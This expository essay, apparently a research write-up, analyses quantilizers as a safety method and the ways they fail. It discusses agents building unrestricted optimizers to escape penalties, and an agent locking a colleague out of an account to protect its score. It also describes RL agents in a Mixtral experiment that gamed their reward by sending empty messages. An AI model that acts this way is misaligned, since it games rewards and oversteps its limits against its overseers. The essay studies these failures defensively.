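Σ γ(a)·|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

As in Kosoy's game over states, an adversary choosing V would put the whole error on the action with the highest ratio P(a)/γ(a), so the score is

F(P) = Σ P(a)·U(a) − ε · max P(a)/γ(a)

The best distribution P is a quantilizer, and ε determines its q.

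For the original ten trades with ε = 2, the best quantilizer scores 23.4, as before. Trade A on its own scores 100 − 2/0.01 = −100, and the best single trade, D, scores 11.7. An agent that uses this score would score lower if it replaced its random choice with a fixed one or built a program that always makes trade A.

*Another view of quantilizers* explains the same result in plain words. The agent treats U as an estimate that tends to be accurate on average across the base distribution, and it plans for the worst case within that limit. In this version the agent can also do nothing, and it acts only if its guaranteed value is positive. For the ten trades, it stops trading once ε reaches 16.85.

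The result depends on how one measures the distance between U and V. If the limit applies to the average squared error, the best distribution weights each action by how far its utility exceeds a threshold, and the cap on P(a)/γ(a) disappears. With the eleven options and a threshold of zero profit, an agent following the squared-error rule writes the trading program 5.6% of the time, about 500 times as often as a quantilizer that draws from all the profitable options. If the limit applies to the largest single error, the agent maximizes U over the actions that γ allows. Someone worried about built optimizers should therefore prefer the average absolute error, which leads to quantilization.

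Infrafunctions can also stay consistent over time. The agent can update one after each observation so that, judged from the start, following the updated infrafunction is at least as good as switching to any other. The agent therefore never gains by rewriting itself as an ordinary maximizer. The drawback is that the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. If a utility function in S does well in those other cases, the agent needs to attend to it less in this one.

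The participant who defended the quantilizer's stability liked infrafunctions but objected that, even with this theorem, most of the difficulty remains in determining ε. In the trading program example, if ε is 2, writing the program every time scores 10,000 − 2/0.0001 = −10,000. The best distribution is a quantilizer with q of about 0.05, which writes the program only 0.2% of the time. But if the operators believe ε is 0.9, writing the program every time scores 1,000, far above any alternative, so the agent always writes it.

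That choice is consistent. If the average error is 900 dollars and the program's base probability is one in 10,000, its hidden damage is at most 9 million dollars, which is less than its profit. But if the true average error is 2,000 dollars, the damage could be 20 million. An estimate from a few hundred ordinary trading days could easily miss the difference, because those days would probably include no such program. The agent has no incentive to abandon its infrafunction in either case, but the wrong error estimate still makes it build the optimizer.

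### Penalties that reach the created agent

As a remedy, the same participant proposed that the operators draw boundaries around familiar states of the world and familiar policies, rather than store all the information about danger in γ. When a plan crosses a boundary, the set S widens to include utility functions that rate the result much lower, so the worst-case score drops. The boundaries should be simple, so that a system can learn them from relatively few examples of normal conditions, or perhaps from an abstract description. They should also be conservative, to give an optimizer less opportunity to find a harmful plan just inside them.

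A limit on states applies regardless of which agent causes the state. Suppose the operators mark any debt above three times the firm's historical maximum as unfamiliar, and the trader writes a program that can borrow on the firm's account. A limit on actions alone might allow this because writing code is an ordinary action, but the debt limit covers the program's loans as well as the trader's.

The agent can then compare creations by their consequences. If the program would earn 10 million dollars but has a 30% chance of crossing the debt boundary, and the worst-case loss beyond it is 50 million, its score is −5 million. A program that earns 2 million and never approaches the boundary scores 2 million. The agent would also have a reason to make its creations randomize. The agent itself randomizes because of the worst-case calculation, and a created agent that uses the same calculation will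 too.

This could save a great deal of work, because with boundaries on states the agent can work out the consequences of one proposed creation when it considers making it. An infrafunction defined only over policies doesn't save this work, because the operators must already have worked out the consequences of most policies to establish the limit ε. Even with boundaries on states, the agent still has to predict what the creation will do, which may be hard if the creation is more capable than the agent. The infrafunction must also either treat the acts of created agents like the agent's own or rely mainly on the states that result.

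The participant admitted that a penalty on unfamiliar states gives the agent an incentive to stop people from causing them. Suppose a colleague has a 5% chance of taking the firm's debt past the boundary, with the same worst-case loss of 50 million dollars. The agent can improve its score by up to 2.5 million by locking the colleague out of the account, even though taking on the debt might be a sensible decision that the firm has never made before. A penalty on the agent's own policies creates no such incentive, but the agent can get around it more easily by building an optimizer. The participant thought the side effect was unavoidable, since an agent has to consider the consequences of the optimizers it creates, and that concern extends easily to all consequences.

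One could try to penalize the agent only for unfamiliar states that it makes more likely than they would be if it did nothing. The agent would then receive no penalty for the colleague's loan, and it would still receive one when it built a program. But if the agent recalculates this do-nothing baseline each day, the baseline includes any program already running, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to switch that program off.

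## Base distributions whose ordinary actions are costly

Building an optimizer is dangerous because it is a rare action with an enormous cost. A quantilizer can also do great harm without taking any rare action, if the ordinary actions in its base distribution γ have a high expected hidden cost. This would be a problem even if the operators knew every probability in γ exactly.

The discussion below *When to use quantilization* gives a simple example in which teachers' pay depends on their students' test scores. Suppose a school hires at random from the top fraction q of teachers, ranked by those scores. If only a few teachers coach students for the test instead of teaching the subject, the cost bound limits how much more likely the school is to hire one of them than if it drew at random from all teachers. But if all teachers coach as much as they can, every score in the base distribution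 is inflated, and no choice of q gives the school a good teacher.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor was concerned about harms that are harder to see. Small choices can have large effects years later, so most ordinary actions may turn out to be either very good or very bad. The expected harm under γ is then high, but an equally high expected benefit offsets it. A quantilizer may cause most of that expected harm without the offsetting benefit.

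Suppose that every trade has a hidden long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000 (in thousands of dollars, as before), with equal probability under γ. The human trader's average hidden effect is zero, but the cost bound includes only harms, so the human's expected hidden cost is 500. At q = 0.01 the bound is 50,000, which is vacuous because no trade can cost more than 1,000. Harmful trades make up half of the base distribution, so the top 1% could consist entirely of them. In that worst case, the average hidden effect falls from 0 to −1,000.

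The worst case occurs only if profit is linked to harm. If the ranking by U is unrelated to the long-run effects, the selected trades still have an average effect of zero. But a link is easy to imagine. A trade may be profitable because it passes a risk on to someone else, while a loan that keeps a sound company alive may earn little this year.

Even a weak link can cancel nearly all of the trading program's gain. At q = 0.2, the program earns 16.55 more than the human, but if 50.8% of its trades are harmful instead of 50%, the average hidden loss is 16.

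The cost also depends on whose forecasts define it. To operators who can't foresee any of the long-run effects, every trade has an expected effect of zero, and so a cost of zero. Taylor's worry was that a superintelligence could predict which trades would turn out well. If the agent uses that knowledge to rank trades by profit, its ranking may be correlated with effects that look like noise to the operators. The operators then have to calculate the cost from what the agent knows, and it is again 500.

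Moral philosophy has a similar problem. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that because many everyday actions have major unforeseeable consequences, the usual moral constraints against doing harm imply, absurdly, that people should do as little as possible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument explains that this follows even if future harms and benefits are equal in expectation, because doing harm counts against a person, while doing good, rather than merely allowing it, earns no matching credit.

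A cautious quantilizer can reach the same conclusion. If it knows only that the human trader's expected hidden cost is at most 500, the best it can do is copy the human, which guarantees a value of 16.45 − 500, or about −484. An agent that acts only when its guaranteed value is positive would stop trading, even though the human's trades are worth 16.45 each on average.

One option is to protect fewer things. MIRI mentioned a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a specified domain. The operators might, for example, count only damage to the stock exchange itself. That could reduce the human's expected cost from 500 to 2 and make the bound useful again, but only for the exchange. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on quantilizing the output of language models, found no difference between this variant and the ordinary algorithm. The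 two are the same algorithm if the variant changes only which costs the operators count.

### Hidden gains as well as hidden losses

The other solution is to count the benefits too. Carey writes the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where I is a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The operators know only that its average under γ is at least −k. The best rule then depends on the possible values of I.

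If I can only be negative, it is a hidden cost with its sign reversed, and quantilization gives the best guarantee, as Taylor proved. Carey extends this to hidden gains with a ceiling G. The proof applies the cost bound to G − I(a), which is never negative, and yields

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − G·(1 − q)/q

The last term accounts for dropping actions whose hidden gains might have made up for the losses. It rises quickly with G. The table gives the best guarantee for the original ten trades when k = 2.

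| Ceiling on hidden gains | Best q | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value of copying the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 23.4 | 14.45 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 15.4 | 14.45 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 14.6 | 14.45 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 14.45 | 14.45 |

If a quantilizer's trades might have hidden gains of up to 20,000 dollars, it can safely do little more than drop trade J, the one that loses money. In the butterfly example, G is 1,000 and k is 0. Even at q = 0.8, the program earns only about 4 more than the human and risks an average hidden loss of 250.

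The result is different if hidden losses cannot exceed L and hidden gains have no limit. An agent that always makes trade A is then guaranteed 100 − L, and copying the human is guaranteed 16.45 − k. With L = 50 and k = 2, these are 50 and 14.45. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 is guaranteed only 33 − 50 = −17, because all of its trades could have the full hidden loss while hidden gains on the trades it dropped keep the human's average acceptable. Choosing at random therefore reduces profit here without adding any protection. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and copying. For these trades, with k = 2, copying is better once L exceeds 85.55.

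If neither gains nor losses have a limit, every rule except exact copying loses its guarantee, because it takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose the human makes trade A 1% of the time and trade J 4% of the time, while a program makes them 1.1% and 3.9% of the time. Let trade A have a hidden loss of 100x and trade J a hidden gain of 25x, where x can be any positive number. The human's average hidden effect is −x + x = 0. The program's is −1.1x + 0.975x = −0.125x, which gets worse without limit as x grows.

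The guarantee allows a single action to have any hidden cost, as long as the average cost under γ is finite and known to be small. For example, an action with a cost of a billion and a probability of one in a billion adds only 1 to the average. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, which isn't quite right. Unlimited hidden gains destroy the guarantee, because they can offset unlimited losses in the same average.

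### When quantilizing beats copying

The formula above also shows when a quantilizer has any advantage over copying the human. Suppose it drops a small share δ of the base distribution, taken from the lowest-rated actions. Expected U rises by about δ times the gap between the average U and the lowest U. The worst-case hidden loss rises by about δ·(k + G). Copying is therefore the best choice whenever

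E_γ[U] − min U ≤ k + G

For the ten trades, the gap on the left is 26.45. If the human's expected hidden cost alone is higher than that, the operators can't improve their guarantee by quantilizing at any q.

In practice they want more than a slight improvement. *When to use quantilization* says that copying will be best for many proxy utilities, and that quantilization wins only if some actions are fairly common under γ and also much better than average. It gives four conditions for a task that suits quantilization:

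- Doing better than the human by a small factor is enough.
- The human puts everything important either into U or into the demonstrations that make up γ.
- The agent doesn't reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody has noticed.
- U rises steeply enough to justify departing from what the human does.

Carey thinks these may hold for some limited tasks. For a fully general autonomous task, the demonstrated actions may have complex effects on the distant future, and Carey considers a model with unlimited gains and losses more suitable.

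One reviewer of this analysis was not very worried about lost benefits. If the quantilizer stopped producing a benefit that people value, they could notice, switch the quantilizer off and add the benefit to U. They couldn't do this for benefits they didn't know about, but the reviewer found that acceptable. It is acceptable if the outcome would be fine without the unknown benefits. But in the butterfly example, only those benefits offset the harm, so each trade does 1,000 more net harm without them, and nobody notices the loss.

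### How cost rises with the proxy

These guarantees assume that harm is distributed among actions in the worst possible way. Stuart Armstrong, who raised the objection to satisficers, asked how quantilizers would perform under more typical distributions, and sketched plots of hidden cost against proxy utility U. In the favorable plot, a large mass of actions has a modest U and a low cost. A thinner tail has a higher U, and only the very thin end of that tail has a high cost. In the unfavorable plot, every action with a high U also has a high cost.

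As an invented example, suppose 90% of γ's probability is on actions with U = 10, 9.9% on actions with U = 50 and 0.1% on actions with U = 100. If hidden cost rises only at the highest U, the three groups have costs of 0, 0 and 1,000. If it rises steadily with U, their costs are 5, 60 and 150.

| q | Expected U | Net value, cost rises late | Net value, cost rises steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 14.05 | 13.05 | 3.5 |
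| 0.5 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 40.5 | −10.4 |
| 0.01 | 55 | −45 | −14 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −900 | −50 |

When cost rises late, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does three times as well as copying. Armstrong points out that a quantilizer can still fail if q is too large or too small. At q = 0.5, most of the selected actions are mediocre, and at q = 0.001, all of them are costly.

When cost rises steadily with U, every step of selection makes the outcome worse, because each rise in U adds more cost than it is worth. Armstrong thinks this mainly means the operators have chosen a terrible proxy. The cost bound still holds comfortably, since at q = 0.1 the expected cost is 60.9, less than six times the base distribution's 10.6.

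The operators see only the column for expected U, which is the same in both cases. Armstrong suggested exploring how U varies over the possible actions with an AI that only answers questions, but that AI can't calculate the hidden cost either. If the operators knew that cost rises late, they wouldn't need a quantilizer, because they could choose an action with U = 50 every time and get a net value of 50.

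In a related result, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimizing a measure harms the true goal depends critically on the tail of the difference between the two. If the tail is long, meaning that very large differences are relatively common, optimizing the measure can harm the true goal. An estimate of the average hidden cost under γ contains no information about that tail.

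Armstrong also considered an agent that chooses at random among actions whose U is within some percentage of the maximum. This agent avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to select only costly ones. In the example, a margin of 50% gives the same result as q = 0.1, while a margin of 10% leaves only the actions with a cost of 1,000. The cost factor depends on how much of γ lies within the margin, so the operators can't fix it in advance as they can by choosing q.

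To make such an agent safer, Armstrong proposed arranging for a good, safe plan to exist. For example, the operators could ask for one paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave the agent some steel, a way to melt it and a pair of manipulator arms. People can see that making a paperclip from these is possible and harmless. Many similar plans probably exist, so the group of plans with a high U and a low cost should be large. Because the operators know the maximum U in advance, they can also set the margin sensibly. The method is limited to tasks that people roughly know how to do, because they must be able to foresee a safe solution.

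### Certifying a rare catastrophe

Suppose the operators want the quantilizer's risk of catastrophe to be below 0.001 at q = 0.01. The cost bound guarantees this if the base distribution's risk is below 10⁻⁵. If that risk were exactly 10⁻⁵, the probability of n independent trials without a catastrophe would be (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 trials. The operators therefore need about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the base distribution's risk is below 10⁻⁵.

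Running 300,000 trials at one a minute, day and night, takes about seven months. If each trial is a whole trading day, they take about 1,200 years. A base distribution that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail the test, because a catastrophe will probably occur during the trials. Unless the trials are simulated, that catastrophe will be real. To have a 95% chance of passing, a base distribution's true risk per trial must be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 60 times lower than the operators require.

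Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares this arithmetic with the size of existing safety tests, asking how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a clean result on all of them shifts the odds by about 0.25%, whereas a single harmful output nearly doubles them. Even 100,000 clean trials can halve the odds only if the rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so that many trials is slightly too few for the operators' target. An audit of eight test suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

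A test that actively searches for harm can provide far more evidence per trial. Kaur describes a procedure that draws out harm 90% of the time from a dangerous system and 10% of the time from a safe one. A single failure to find harm then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of one in a thousand. Such a test is less useful for a base distribution, because the cost bound depends on how often harmful actions occur, and a search shows only that they exist. If the operators know γ exactly, they can look up the probability of each harmful action they find and add these probabilities, but the total is only a lower bound on the base distribution's risk, since the search may have missed other harmful actions.

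Testing the quantilizer itself takes far fewer samples. About 3,000 clean samples from its output are enough to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 0.001, and operators can inspect the sampled actions without carrying them out if they can recognize a catastrophic one. However, the result applies only to one proxy utility and one q. Testing the base distribution takes a hundred times as many samples, but the result covers every proxy utility, including future ones.

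Both calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a trade can cause a crash only when the market is fragile, and the market is fragile one year in ten. Then 300,000 trades without a crash in a calm year count as a single observation and provide almost no evidence about the risk in a fragile year.

Testers need far fewer tests if they know the steps that lead to a catastrophe. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tests that start an AI agent at each milestone of a dangerous task and record whether it passes. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps in a row. By the paper's formula, if the agent fails all 13 tests at each step, testers can be 95% confident that a single run completes all four steps with probability at most 10⁻⁵. This takes 52 tests instead of 300,000, because the product of the four probabilities is tiny even if each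 step is only moderately unlikely.

The saving shrinks when the agent can make repeated attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. With ten clean tests at each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can certify this for only ten attempts.

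The method also requires that no other route lead to the catastrophe, and that no step be more likely in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check these requirements. If a hidden condition makes all four steps succeed together, the probability of completing them is the probability of that condition, which 13 tests per step can easily miss. Butterfly effects don't meet the requirements, because nobody can list the steps by which an ordinary trade does harm decades later.

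### Narrow and broad base distributions

Since testing is so expensive, the operators might prefer a narrower base distribution that leaves out doubtful actions. If they restrict the trading program to trades D, E, F and G, keeping the relative frequencies, then at q = 0.2 it makes trade D every time, for a profit of 25, compared with 33 under the full distribution. If trade A carries all the hidden cost, the narrow distribution gives the better net value whenever the crash would do more than 160 of damage. However, lowering q further can't raise the narrow distribution's profit above 25.

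Narrowing works here because the harm comes from a rare trade. In the butterfly example, common trades are as likely to be harmful as rare ones, so leaving out the rare ones reduces profit without reducing the expected hidden cost of 500.

A base distribution can also be too narrow by accident. A nearly perfect prediction of what one person will do in one exact situation may put almost all the probability on a single action, and a quantilizer then takes that action at almost any q. One suggested remedy is to collect the person's responses under varied circumstances, such as listing the options in a different order, making the room slightly warmer or having the person think of random words first. This broadens γ, but it can introduce mistakes. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket will choose worse if the experimenters have changed the temperature of the room.

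*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a larger step in the same direction. Its base distribution comes from asking a language model how a good person would carry out a task. Asking how a good and extremely capable person would do it makes success more likely, but also makes some bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose helpful invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

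That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since moderate selection tripled the net value in the example where cost rises late. A commenter replied that quantilizers aren't meant to make such models safer, but to be safer than other optimizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter thought an unsafe base distribution was a more important weakness than the loss of safety from filtering.

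For a task that either succeeds or fails, the better of two base distributions is the one with fewer catastrophes per success. Suppose a sample from γ succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability d. If U ranks successes first, the quantilizer succeeds reliably when q is at most s, and at q = s the bound on its risk is d/s. An ordinary professional might succeed once in 1,000 attempts and cause a catastrophe once in ten million, which gives a bound of one in 10,000. An exceptional expert who succeeds once in ten attempts has the same bound with a catastrophe rate 100 times higher, at one in 100,000. Leaving out some of γ's actions therefore lowers the bound only if it removes a larger share of the catastrophes than of the successes.

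The expert's distribution is also easier to certify. To show that the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000, the operators need about 30 million clean trials of the professional, but only 300,000 of the expert.

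## Learned and misestimated base distributions

All these calculations assumed the agent samples from γ, the true distribution of human behavior. In practice, the operators have only records of what people did, so they train a statistical model on those records. The agent then samples from this learned base distribution, γ̂.

The cost bound still holds relative to γ̂, because its proof works for any base distribution. But the operators' confidence usually comes from the record of people, who have traded for decades without causing a crash. To apply that record to γ̂, the operators need to know how far γ̂ can be from γ.

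### Two bounds for an estimated base

The ceiling on each action is now Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q. Dividing both sides by γ(a) gives the cost factor relative to true human behavior:

max Q(a)/γ(a) ≤ (1/q) · max γ̂(a)/γ(a)

If the model assigns some trade twice its true probability, the guarantee is half as strong. If the model gives any probability to a trade that people never make, the ratio of modeled to true probability is infinite and this bound provides no guarantee.

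A second bound survives such errors if no action can cost more than some amount C. It uses the total variation distance,

ε = ½ · Σ |γ̂(a) − γ(a)|

which is the most by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any set of actions. Errors raise the expected cost only where the model overestimates an action's probability. Those overestimates add up to ε, and each unit of misplaced probability costs at most C, so E_γ̂[c] ≤ E_γ[c] + εC. The quantilizer then satisfies

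E_Q[c] ≤ (E_γ[c] + εC)/q

Suppose a model of the human trader gives trade A a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01 and trade J 0.03 instead of 0.04. If trade A sets off a crash that costs 1,000, the human's expected cost is 10. At q = 0.2, the program makes trade A 10% of the time, for an expected cost of 100. Both bounds are also exactly 100. The first is 10 × 5 × 2, and the second is (10 + 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.2.

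The second bound is vacuous once ε reaches q, because it then allows an expected cost of C or more. Operators who lower q to get better results therefore need a proportionally more accurate model. To keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.001 at q = 0.01, they need ε to be at most 10⁻⁵, even if people never cause catastrophes. Estimating the frequency of just one trade that people make half the time takes 2.5 billion observations for a standard error of 10⁻⁵. Most of that precision is unnecessary, since only overestimates of harmful actions matter, but the operators don't know which actions are harmful.

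### What a small prediction loss can hide

Developers seldom measure a model by either of these quantities. They measure how well it predicts, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence, an average log-ratio between two distributions:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/R(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The order of the two distributions matters because the first supplies the weights. Standard training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln γ̂(a) over recorded human actions. The cross-entropy equals KL(γ‖γ̂), with the human distribution first, plus a constant that depends only on γ. An action that people never take has zero weight in this sum, so overrating it raises the loss only by taking a small amount of probability away from real human actions.

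Suppose a model copies the human trader perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise makes trade K, which no human has ever made. Its probability for every human trade is 99% of the true value, so KL(γ‖γ̂) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If U ranks trade K above all the others, then at q = 0.01 the selected fraction contains only trade K. More generally, mixing in 1% of any non-human behavior raises the prediction loss by at most about 0.01 nats (less if that behavior overlaps with human behavior), but the whole selected fraction may be non-human.

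A model that leaves out trade A and is otherwise right makes the opposite error. Its prediction loss is infinite, because people sometimes make trade A and the model gives it zero probability. But every other trade becomes only 1% more likely than it should be, so the guarantee is almost intact, though the program earns less.

| Model | KL(γ‖γ̂) | Largest γ̂/γ | Choice at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
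| Exact | 0 | 1 | A every time, profit 100 |
| 1% trade K | 0.01 | infinite | K every time |
| Trade A left out | infinite | 1.01 | B every time, profit 40 |

Omissions like this happen easily. After 100 recorded trades, there is a 37% chance that the human hasn't made trade A once, and a model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it zero probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a similar example to explain why prediction loss is a poor guide to how useful a language model will be. They instead measure the share of the true distribution that the model makes at least N times too rare, called the coverage profile, and prove that it determines whether best-of-N sampling succeeds. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL(γ‖γ̂) kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

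But coverage depends on the ratio γ/γ̂, and the cost factor depends on its inverse. The model that gives trade K a 1% probability has nearly perfect coverage, so a developer who selects models by how well best-of-N works on them learns nothing about that 1%.

A low enough prediction loss does give some protection. Let L be KL(γ‖γ̂). For any set of actions that people never take, the model's probability is at most 1 − e^(−L), which is less than L, so the quantilizer's probability is less than L/q. To keep non-human actions below one in a thousand at q = 0.01, the operators need L to be about 10⁻⁵ nats or less. For actions that people occasionally take, the general inequality gives a weaker bound, ε ≤ √(L/2), so a loss of 0.01 nats is compatible with an error of 7%.

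Worse, the operators can't determine L from their training curves. A perfect model of the ten trades has a cross-entropy of 2.065 nats, and the model contaminated with trade K has 2.075. Without the perfect model for comparison, an operator who sees 2.075 can't tell whether the model is flawed or the trader is slightly less predictable. Chen and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can estimate the divergence from samples alone, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. Developers can estimate it when a model imitates another model, because they can look up the imitated model's probabilities.

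### Errors over a long plan

Whole-plan quantilization avoids multiplying the 1/q factor over repeated choices, but the model's errors still multiply. If γ̂ overestimates the probability of each step in a harmful 100-step plan by 10%, it overestimates the plan's probability by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. At q = 0.01, expected harm can then reach about 1.4 million times that of human behavior.

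Contamination also builds up over the steps of a plan. If each step has a 1% chance of being non-human, 63% of 100-step plans contain at least one such step, and an unlucky ranking could fill the selected fraction with these plans even at q = 0.6. The divergence for the whole plan is about 1 nat, although the loss per step looks excellent. A real model may do worse, because after one odd step it has to predict what people would do in a situation they never reach.

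Chen and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a simple class of language models. For any model learned from n training texts of H words or word fragments each, some true distribution makes the model's divergence at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4. If the texts are 1,000 fragments long, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 10⁻⁵ in that class requires more than 25 million texts.

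### Where the spread of actions comes from

Better prediction may not solve all of these problems, because a very accurate model can leave γ̂ too narrow, with nearly all the probability on one action. A commenter raised this with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, and added that a less accurate model would not help, because the other actions in γ̂ would then reflect the learning algorithm more than they reflect the person.

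Suppose a model assigns 99.9% probability to the trade the human will actually make, and the other 0.1% is error. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 will almost always copy the human, but one with q = 0.001 may sample only from the error.

Shah said he didn't have a great answer, but suggested broadening γ̂ by predicting what the person would do under slightly varied conditions. He reasoned that people pass over most of the plans they could have followed because they don't think of them, rather than because they judge them bad.

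This lets the operators use a larger q, though it doesn't reduce the model's error. If the varied conditions produce a broad range of real human trades and the error stays at 0.1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 can do considerably better than the average trade, and at most 2% of its choices come from the error.

The commenter had also wondered whether the human could act unpredictably on purpose, but didn't see how. Another participant proposed dropping the human model and giving actions higher probability the less they would affect the agent's ability to pursue other goals. This removes the error in predicting people, but it also means the human record is no longer evidence that the base distribution is safe.

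### Ignorance that more data does not remove

The spread in a model's predictions can come from real variation in what people do or from the model's own uncertainty, and only the real variation belongs in γ. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn reward, exploits the model's uncertainty. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually penalize KL(agent‖base) to keep the agent close to a base model that imitates human text. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as a closely related approach.

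Because KL divergence is asymmetric, KL(agent‖human) may be infinite even when training makes KL(human‖base) small and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖base) small. In the proof, a human never performs some action, but the base model gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the base model exactly has a penalty of zero, yet it sometimes performs that action.

The main theorem shows that an ideal learner keeps such probability in place no matter how much data it has seen. The learner, ξ, is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models of behavior. It starts with a simplicity prior, which gives each model a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits. The weights then shift toward models that predicted the data well. Trusted people take the first k actions, and ξ learns from them. After that, an agent tries to maximize a utility function U that imperfectly states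 what its designers want.

Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, such as the first day on which the stock exchange opens late. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes it, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies, in bits,

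KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history))

The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term is the program length for the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to everything so far. This term has no simple meaning, but adjusting v can make the product easy to compute.

The proof modifies each of the learner's models of the human trader so that, once the exchange has opened late, the model searches for the policy that maximizes U and follows it. The modified version is also among the learner's hypotheses. Its program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the right-hand side of the inequality, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two models make identical predictions until the exchange opens late, so earlier observations cannot favor either one. When the exchange does open late, at least 2^(−Δ)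 of the learner's total weight is therefore on models that switch to maximizing U.

More data does help on ordinary days. After n days without trade K, a reasonable estimate of its probability on the next ordinary day is around 1/n. But the number of training actions k doesn't appear in the theorem. A longer history matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the clock, since reaching step one trillion is a new event with a very short description. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

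The agent can imitate the base model until such an event occurs, saving its allowed divergence for when deviating uses little of it.

To draw a conclusion about harm from the theorem, Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal utility is unacceptably risky and that the agent is clever enough to find a strategy that achieves it. Near-maximal utility could be this risky if, for example, an agent can secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of the reward from people. The learner is an idealization that no computer can run, but they defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real learners as they improve.

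Switching to another measure of distance doesn't help. If the limit applies to the total variation distance between agent and base, the agent does best by moving as much probability as the limit allows onto actions that are optimal under U, even when the base imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that are impossible under the base.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

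Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also supplied the base distribution for the teacher's words. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a transcript of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

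The experimenters first tried a fixed penalty per token, as companies do. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole transcript could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

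The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tends to send an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Starting this pattern adds a lot of KL divergence because a silent teacher is unlikely under Mixtral, but after a few empty exchanges Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost none. The agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into a transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the agents with that budget only partly adopted the silence.

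GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent with less optimization.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the experimenters doubled the transcript length to 512 tokens but kept the same total divergence budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. They advise developers to count divergence over a whole conversation.

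A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real human behavior than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess about the data, and web text may include many broken transcripts with empty lines. In that case, Mixtral predicted its training text correctly, but the text was a poor guide to how teachers behave.

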